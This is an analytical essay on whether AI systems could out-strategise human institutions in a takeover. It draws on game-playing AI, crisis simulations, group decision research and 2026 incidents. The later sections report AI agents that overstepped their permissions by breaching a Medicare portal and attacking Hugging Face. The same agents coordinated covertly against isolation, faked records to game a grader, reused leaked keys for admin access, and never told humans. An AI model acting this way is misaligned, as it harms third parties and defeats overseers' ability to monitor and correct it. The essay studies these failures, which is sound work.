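Later attempts at defence have made the flaw more expensive to exploit without removing it. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

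- Studying the attack: KataGo practised from positions in which the trick was under way. New attackers still beat it, and one found an unrelated weakness, which led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.
- Repeated attack and defence: a defender and an attacker trained against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained one won 81% of games at a moderate search setting, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender.
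- A different kind of neural network: the researchers replaced KataGo's usual design with a vision transformer, and the ring attack worked on that too.

More search helped KataGo somewhat. *Beyond the Board* reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at that higher level of search. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training only against itself gives KataGo little reason to explore such positions. People can easily handle all the variants of the ring.

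This history supports the view that humans equipped with AI could beat a better strategist. People had used KataGo since 2019, but there is no known use of the trick before a machine found it. But the researchers had advantages that people might not have in a takeover. They could play against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and losing did them no harm. A developer could search its own models for flaws in the same way before releasing them, but this would be much harder with a system that had already escaped and was changing.

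### Poker and Diplomacy

Poker adds hidden information. Players can't see each other's cards, and they have to bluff unpredictably. In 2017, the program Libratus beat four top professionals at the two-player version of no-limit Texas hold'em. Two years later, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables. Both programs played close to an equilibrium strategy and didn't try to study their opponents' habits.

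They could rely on equilibrium play because nobody started behind, although *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) points out that a player who adapts to real opponents can win more. Equilibrium play can't guarantee even a draw for a chess player who starts without a queen, because an opponent who plays perfectly will win. An AI system that began with few resources would be in a similar position and would have to count on people making mistakes.

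Language models were unreliable at poker in early 2026. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that they misunderstood facts, relied on rules of thumb and often chose actions that didn't match their reasoning. Further training improved the style of their reasoning but didn't make it accurate enough. Connecting a model to external tools produced much stronger play. A few months later, *PokerSkill* (2026) reported expert-level play without extra training or programs that solve the game.

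In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of the early 20th century. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders simultaneously, and they can break their promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero reached human level by combining a language model with a separate planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose language models with no special training for the game. Each played France against six copies of a smaller model, and the game rejected 6–14% of their orders as invalid. Even so, OpenAI's o3 typically built a large army while staying on good terms with the other players. That combination helps a player with a small lead, who would be in trouble if the others united.

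*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) compared people with language-model agents in a conquest game that involved negotiation. Humans won 41.5% of games from 82 starting positions, significantly more than the baseline agents. The agents often sent deceptive messages, but humans broke more of their agreements. The researchers inferred deception from the agents' private reasoning, so they couldn't measure it in people. The agents may have lost some games by keeping promises, though doing so might win them more allies among players who expect to meet again. The experiment dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

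### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and signalled intentions they did not mean to follow. They were willing to use nuclear weapons, though they rarely launched an all-out strategic attack. No model gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure, and at most a model reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

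In Payne's simulation, the models often behaved like two drivers in Chicken who both refuse to swerve, and the situation became more dangerous when each side treated the other's threats as credible.

Other experiments have found similar behaviour in older models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment where models chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. They escalated at the start, none of them de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario.

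Willingness to escalate isn't the same as strategic skill, because a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and data centres that an AI system needs. A system that played this way might ruin both sides without gaining control, though it might also frighten a cautious government into giving way. But the models were playing roles with nothing at stake, and Payne matched them against each other, so the results can't show how the models would fare against experienced human leaders.

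### What board games leave out

Players in politics can invent new kinds of moves, unlike players in chess and Go, where the rules are fixed. titotal expects the more intelligent side to benefit from secrets, new technology, betrayal and the much larger number of possible strategies. People can also change the rules, for example by banning a system from financial markets or cutting off its electricity. titotal notes that a rogue AI caught early might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for power and servers.

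In chess, both players can see every piece and know that the game has begun. An AI system, however, could prepare in secret, and a commenter on titotal's article argued that it would not reveal itself while it was weak. By hiding, it could avoid the equivalent of playing a queen down. But people could also set traps, such as fake opportunities to escape, and the AI system would have trouble telling which opportunities were real.

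Odds games also forbid allies. The organisers of the Leela matches treat help from another engine as cheating, which removes the advantage Barak and Edelman expect people to have. Someone with an extra rook and an ordinary chess engine would almost certainly beat Leela. In a takeover, people could use any AI they could trust, and the AI system could recruit people.

Practice also matters. titotal lost dozens of games before beating a Stockfish that started without a rook, and Xiong had a losing record on the first day against Leela. Each could study what had gone wrong and start again from the same position. People might learn from small, failed takeover attempts, but a successful one would, by definition, leave them no chance to try again.

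Finally, a chess player has to move on their turn and can't win by switching off the opponent. People don't have to outplay an AI system if they can keep it away from critical work or shut it down. The system can also wait to act until people depend on it too much to do either. Whether people would restrict it or shut it down in time depends more on how quickly their institutions can notice a threat and agree to act than on any individual's skill at strategy.

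## How consistent and how fast human institutions are

The argument that an AI could take over with only better strategy than human institutions depends on the claim that those institutions contradict themselves and react slowly. These are separate weaknesses. A dictatorship, for example, can follow one policy for decades and still take months to notice a spy. Researchers have studied the consistency of groups for decades, mathematically and in the laboratory. The best evidence on speed comes from a 2026 case in which an AI agent broke into an Australian government system and a minister later released the officials' emails about it.

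### Consistent members, inconsistent groups

A group can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) illustrates this with a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
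|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but most of them accept each of the two conditions for liability and most reject liability. Three ministers could be inconsistent in the same way about an AI system. Two might believe that it caused a blackout, and two that switching it off would restore the power, yet two might vote to leave it running because only one holds both beliefs.

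Such contradictions are not rare. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the first two questions, the court contradicts itself in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. The chance approaches 25% as the group gets larger.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers while meeting three conditions:

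- Universal domain: the procedure works for any consistent views the members may hold.
- Anonymity: every member's view has the same weight.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

Real institutions avoid the inconsistency by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. If a president decides alone, the institution gives up anonymity and can be as consistent as one person. A court can give up systematicity by voting only on the contract and the breach and deducing the verdict, which would make this defendant liable. If it voted only on the verdict instead, the defendant would not be liable. Institutions can therefore be consistent, but whoever chooses the procedure may also choose the outcome.

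### Governments as collections of organisations

Voting is only a small part of what governments do, as the political scientist Graham Allison pointed out in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) explains that Allison attacked the habit of treating a state as a single rational person and proposed two alternatives. In the organisational process model, a government's actions come from large organisations following their own procedures. For example, Soviet crews built missile sites in Cuba to the layout they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. In the governmental politics model, officials with different interests and biases bargain over policy, so the result may be something none of them would have chosen.

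Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen went further in 1972 with the garbage can model, which they based partly on universities. In the model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for decisions move through an organisation largely independently, and outcomes depend on which ones happen to coincide. A committee that meets to discuss AI risks might spend the afternoon on a software contract because the official who favours it turned up and the security expert was away. In their computer simulations, organisations often made a decision before anyone had attached a problem to it, or after the problem had moved elsewhere, and so solved nothing.

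An opponent would exploit each of these failings differently. An AI system could learn an organisation's standard procedures and plan around them, much as Carl learns Ann's machine in matching pennies. An organisation that works like a garbage can is hard to predict, but an attacker might not need to predict it if it rarely got round to responding to attacks. All three models explain how governments go wrong, but they don't measure how often.

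### Where groups beat individuals

Groups look better in laboratory experiments. Typically, some participants play a game alone while others play in groups of two to five, who talk face to face or by computer and must agree on a single move. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) reviewed 25 years of such studies in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* and found that groups usually play closer to what game theory predicts for rational, selfish players. Charness and Sutter (2012) reached the same conclusion in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*. The effect sizes below come from their annotated list of studies, *Suggested further reading*.

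| Game | Rules | How groups differed from individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | One side proposes how to split a sum; if the other refuses, both get nothing | Groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves |
| Dictator game | One side decides alone how much to give the other | Groups of three gave almost 40% less; groups of two gave about the same |
| Trust game | One side sends money, which the experimenter multiplies, and the other may return some | Groups sent less in one study and about the same in another |
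| Centipede game | The total grows as long as neither side stops and takes the larger share | Groups stopped earlier |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side cooperates or defects | Groups defected more often in nearly all the early studies |

In the game most relevant to a contest of wits, players try to name two-thirds of the average number chosen. Groups and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, but groups moved towards zero faster over the next three. Groups also won more money when playing against individuals, because they were better at predicting their opponents' choices. Groups can reason better about facts too. The blog Conversable Economist describes a puzzle in which 85% of individuals judged a woman more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be correct. Groups of two or three made this mistake less often. In another experiment,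 discussion reduced overconfidence by 24%.

Groups aren't necessarily slower than individuals, either. Alan Blinder and John Morgan had people steer a simulated economy, alone or as a committee, and the committees decided just as quickly, measured by how much information they collected before acting. That measure doesn't include the time it takes to convene a meeting of ministers.

Some weaknesses are as bad in groups as in individuals, or worse. Kugler and colleagues describe a study in which groups were more likely than individuals to keep spending on a failing project. That would be a serious fault in an institution that has already built its services around a dangerous AI system. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one or two members have. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* reports three large experiments in which groups were as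 susceptible as individuals to biases that make conflict more likely. Neither a hierarchy nor an equal vote helped much, and diverse groups did no better. *Same Process, Different Outcomes* (2015) found that when members disagreed about a bid for a company, the median proposal prevailed rather than the best one. As a result, groups did better than individuals on a simple version of the task but worse on a harder one.

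Kim and colleagues tested teams of five in a game modelled on an international crisis. A threatened country knows whether it is strong or weak and decides whether to give in or escalate. The country that made the threat doesn't know, and must either fight or back down. Teams were more likely than individuals to choose the best reply to how their opponents actually played, but the outcomes were no closer to equilibrium, and the voting rule changed them significantly. If each member has a 20% chance of voting to fight, a team that needs three votes fights 6% of the time, while one that needs only one vote fights 67% of the time. Real voters would adjust to the rule, but two governments with the same information and equally sensible ministers could still behave very differently under different voting rules.

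These results weaken the claim that institutions are worse strategists than the people in them. But they apply less to governments than to small teams, because most of the studies used what Kugler and colleagues call unitary groups, whose members all gain or lose together. A finance ministry and a defence ministry don't share a payoff in that way, and Allison's models are mostly about what happens when the parts of a government have different interests.

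Being rational in this sense may also be a handicap. Groups expect other groups to be greedy, so talking before the game does less to build trust between groups than between individuals. A defence against AI takeover might need dozens of wary institutions to trust one another within days. Somewhat encouragingly, in another experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, teams of five cooperated more than individuals did when the temptation to defect was fairly weak.

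### A simulated AI crisis in Washington

The research organisation RAND has tested officials and analysts on a scenario much closer to a takeover attempt. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, who had to recommend to the US president how to respond. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. One group consisted of 11 officials, and another had one official and 11 analysts.

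In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

In all four runs, the response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, participants would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would want China's help to lock down networks as fast as possible. They saw no way to do both. They also doubted that the government could shut down robots and vehicles on a large scale, since private companies run them and many are imported. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect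 first, so they used the government's standard list of critical sectors. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some members wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Participants found some steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as building better defences for critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating suspect data centres. Once they knew that the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back but did not know how. All four also wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and participants suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis.

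Time pressure made drastic action more attractive. Participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. A government might therefore be more willing to take extreme steps when it knows least about its opponent.

Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation. Two hours is enough to find out which facts a decision depends on and which plans are missing, but the exercise can't show how long a real government would take, because the script supplies the answer about the attacker after exactly one week. Participants also didn't have to carry out their recommendations or face the consequences. Many thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the scenario had already let the agents spread everywhere. Girven, writing about the wider RAND project, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios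 and more than 1,400 player hours. Repeating a scenario can show whether different people get stuck at the same point, but it won't make the timing more realistic.

### Response times in 2026

A real incident gives better evidence about how fast institutions respond. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

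| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
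| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The agent needed about an hour for the breach, and the news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI told no one in the government for the first 83 of those days. The company discovered the breach only by looking back through billions of runs of its agents, and then took about four more weeks to report it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it had taken too long, according to ABC News. Most of the delay therefore occurred at a fast-moving AI company rather than in the government bureaucracy.

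The government also moved slowly during its nine days. OpenAI had emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. A weekend then added to the delay. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cyber security coordinator, who were best placed to judge the incident, were among the last to hear of it, on about 19 September.

Officials would probably have moved faster if they had thought more was at stake. According to the email, there was no sign that the agent had seen personal records or kept its access. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", because the data consisted of aggregated statistics. The case is better evidence of how Australia would respond to preparations for an attack, since a careful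 AI system would try to make each step look minor. It can't show how Australia would respond to an open attack.

Agreeing on rules takes longer still. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, 124 days after the signing. These deadlines suggest how long cooperative companies and a willing government allow themselves when there is no emergency.

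Institutions can act much faster when they have decided in advance what to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Such a switch would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. It also can't stop copies running on other people's computers. A faster switch would not shorten the slow part, which is noticing the problem and deciding to give the order.

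### Whether disunity protects

Some of the disorganisation that slows institutions down may also make them harder to conquer. No single office controls humanity's armies, power stations, courts and banks, so an AI system that captured one government would still face the others. It would also have to predict how thousands of organisations would react, including many whose own members can't predict what they will decide.

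Having many institutions makes an attack harder if any one of them can stop it, but easier if the attacker needs only one to let it through. Suppose ten institutions could each cut off an AI system, and the system has a 70% chance of deceiving any one of them. Its chance of deceiving all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Now suppose instead that it needs only one of ten companies to rent it computers without asking questions, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. Its chance of success is then about 65%. An attacker would therefore look for plans that need only one institution to fail.

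The 3% figure also depends on the institutions deciding independently. If all ten relied on the same AI model for security advice, one deception might work on all of them, and the attacker's chance would return to 70%.

Inconsistent groups can still be predictable, because their errors aren't random. If committees tend to adopt the median proposal, an attacker can concentrate on persuading the member whose views are in the middle. If they share their members' biases towards conflict, an attacker can provoke them.

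An opponent can also exploit divisions within an institution. List and Pettit describe a voting paradox named after the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. It could easily arise in a choice between banning an AI system, licensing it and doing nothing.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | Ban | License | Do nothing |
| Faction 2 | License | Do nothing | Ban |
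| Faction 3 | Do nothing | Ban | License |

If the factions are equally large, a majority prefers a ban to a licence, a licence to doing nothing, and doing nothing to a ban. The majority's preferences are cyclic, like those of the academic with three contracts, even though each faction's preferences are consistent. When the chamber votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option held back always wins. An AI system that wanted to be left alone would not have to change anyone's opinion. It would only need a friendly chairman to hold the first vote between the ban and the licence.

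The danger is greater between countries. The RAND participants would have treated China as an enemy or an indispensable partner depending on who had attacked, so forged evidence of Chinese involvement could have made them lose the ally they most needed. An attacker could also recruit one side of an existing quarrel. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox had also weakened the defenders. The Tlaxcalans sensibly joined him against an old enemy, but they ended up under Spanish rule.

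Groups that suspect each other of greed will be slow to form a coalition, but they would probably also be slow to accept an AI system's offer of an alliance. A rival that learned of a secret deal would have good reason to expose it.

Institutions can keep some of the protection that disunity gives them, and lose less speed, by making an AI system easier to stop than to restart. Suppose any one of five officials can order a halt, but three must agree before the system runs again. An attacker with a 70% chance of deceiving each official independently would have only a 17% chance of deceiving all five, and any official who wasn't deceived could halt the system without waiting for a meeting. The rule would also produce more false alarms. If each official wrongly ordered a halt in 2% of months, the system would stop without good reason in almost 10% of months, and its users would soon press for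 a rule that made halting harder.

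## Whether AI agents that are not ideally coherent can act together

The weaknesses of human institutions would matter less if AI agents were just as bad at working together. In his population argument, Karnofsky assumes that they would be good at it but doesn't explain how. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence that they can work together. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

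### Why copies might find coordination easy or hard

Copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to understand situations and each other in the same way. They can exchange messages within seconds. A copy may also lose little by ending its own run to help the others. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing a test, and can give up that chance to discover something that raises the chances of 500 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the other agents gain 0.5 passes and the group loses only the 0.05 that the first agent gave up. But the agent will accept this trade only if it cares about the others' results.

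Other features make coordination harder. An agent usually keeps no memory after its run ends, so long projects depend on written records. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, and agents with different tasks may need the same computers for different purposes. Agents in a large group also can't all consult one another, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

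OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. It describes what two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because nobody can reach the flag through that flaw. According to OpenAI, 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research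 model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known request for help from other agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to agents taking ExploitGym but let the test continue |
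| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out a shared internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the agents' messages, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | New agents start exchanging messages, and one sets up what becomes the main message board |
| 9 July | A coordinator starts assigning work to other agents |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online, and shares them |
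| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and most agents on the board join in |
| 12 July | At about 01:30, most of the agents stop at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | Agents in a separate test set off an alarm at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
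| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board. But of 533 agents active there around the time of the attack, over 90% took part in it, though some may have done so only briefly. A low rate of misbehaviour among isolated agents may therefore be a poor guide to how many would join in once they were in contact.

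### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. About ten hours later, a copy with the same task arrived with a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer before its run ended. The first agent sent the copy a file of notes and handed over its projects. The copy then became the main coordinator, writing in its reasoning that it should delegate and "not own everything". While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it.

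Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. They also developed rules that let an agent claim a job, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. On 13 July, 19 agents sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

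Shared training seems to have helped. Agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, and two agents apparently came up with the idea of personal mailboxes independently. Written records partly made up for the lack of memory, letting later agents use the work of an earlier group after most of its members had stopped running. The agents that set off OpenAI's alarm on 19 July ran on a different model and had not taken part in the attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* explains that they found digital keys the earlier group had left in shared storage, and used them to gain administrator access to OpenAI's computers.

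### Disagreements and sacrifices

The rules sometimes worked well. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent that owned it did not reply. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and uploaded the backup when no one vetoed it. The owner thanked it after returning. In another case, an agent asked permission to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent complied.

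At other times coordination broke down. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

Some experiments were likely to ruin the chance that the agent running them would succeed at its own task, so recruiters looked for volunteers whose budgets had almost run out or who believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours, but agreed after another agent argued that the results would "save hundreds". But the agent that first proposed a way to send back information from finished runs cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

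The volunteers usually had little to lose, so their sacrifices are weak evidence that agents with good prospects would do the same. Still, Wijk and colleagues found little sign of free-riding. Most agents shared what they discovered even when it didn't help with their own tasks, which is better than many human coalitions manage.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Cotra points out in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they kept working together anyway. They had concluded from a paper about the test that an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They set out to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face largely hoping to learn how the grader worked.

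Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
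| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents feared a grader that would check the records, but OpenAI had not included one, so they could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they already had. Hundreds of copies shared this mistaken belief, and by working together they spread it instead of correcting it. Their error was systematic, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that random errors grew as models worked for longer. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board, so in this case working for longer led many agents to make the same mistake.

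The agents on the board did correct some errors. When their computers began restarting unexpectedly, one agent confidently predicted when the next wave of restarts would come. The prediction failed, and other agents soon rejected its theory. The belief about the grader was much harder to test, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, before it could learn its score. Like human institutions, teams of agents may correct themselves well only when they get quick feedback.

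### Why none of them told a human

Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but their objections rarely changed what they did. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A third continued the attack but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

An AI-assisted search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to contact anyone. A few treated the message board as the proper authority and reported problems there.

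If each of 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions were closely linked. Human conspiracies often fail because one member talks, and a group of copies may not have this weakness. But if a developer managed to train a model to report such behaviour reliably, the copies' similarity could lead nearly all of them to report it.

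### How the attack ended and how people found out

Nobody has explained why most of the agents stopped on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, including those of all eleven agents that an AI analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day, one guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the board that a login had stopped working. By then, the agents had not found a general way to fool the imaginary grader.

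Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they broke in. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alarm went off two days later, eight days after the break-in.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, the staff on call saw agents using another board but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Even after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice and to act, and the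 AI newsletter Interconnects argues that the company was not watching its models closely enough. As in the Medicare case, people were slow to understand what had happened and to decide that it mattered.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, these agents described their plans openly in their reasoning, and agents that hid their plans would be harder to catch.

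### How reliable the evidence is

The transcripts cover just over 90% of the activity on the main board. Many are millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found no specific case of the model lying to them but could not rule it out. They also worried that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, which could make those agents seem better organised or better intentioned than they were.

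OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from the redactions they point out. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

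Such material is also easy to misread. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was part of the names of two agents, including the main coordinator.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects that the written reasoning may be a story the model produces after the fact, using familiar themes from its training text. If so, the reasons in the table and the talk of sacrifice and helping peers may not be what caused the agents' behaviour. But the objection doesn't apply to the handover of notes, the assignments or the break-in, because those are actions rather than explanations.

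### How close this came to a takeover

The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute between those who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and those who see an ordinary security failure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a "civilization", a description that Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) calls controversial. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* argues that the two reports undermine the idea of a "rogue AI".

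Cotra takes the most alarming view. In a personal essay quoted by the newsletter Platformer, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was comparing the incident with cases from about six months earlier, when single agents cheated by editing tests or finding answer files, not giving a probability. Cotra imagines agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, drawing in newer models and weakening the systems meant to detect them. The company would meanwhile hand over more of its work to AI, and governments and armies would come to depend on it.

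The later steps differ in kind from what happened in July because they require people to keep supplying computers and delegating work for months without noticing, and agents to care about events long after their own runs end. Another jump in scale and ambition could make the first step likely without making the rest likely. But Cotra is right that the agents put little effort into hiding from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents faked the record of a command to fool the grader. A group that used the same techniques on human investigators would leave a much less complete record.

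Before the August reports, however, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that the incident showed extreme pursuit of a goal in one test, not a lasting drive for power. A commenter on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's blog said that the agents had not resisted being shut down. Later evidence largely supports both points, but not the idea that each agent cared only about its own task, because many helped others for no clear benefit and collected access that might be useful later.

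OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In its preliminary tests, using the instructions and software from its public products made models over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. But in a population as large as Karnofsky imagines, even a low rate of attacks could involve many agents.

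### Teams that work under human direction

For comparison, the investigators' own AI agents worked as a team with permission. Some managed large trees of sub-agents, which searched transcripts, classified messages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. People could not have done this work in the time available. But one agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

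Both teams were good at dividing up a huge amount of work and much worse at judging which parts of it mattered. The authorised team had people to check some of its results, whereas the agents on the board mostly had other copies to do this. This compares only two cases, and the investigators had little time to improve their team's instructions.

The two kinds of teamwork may also have a common origin. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate tasks to a small number of sub-agents through an official communication tool. It believes that some agents generalised from this training and began to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training agents to work together could therefore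 also make them better at colluding, unless developers teach them when not to cooperate.

### What the agents still lacked

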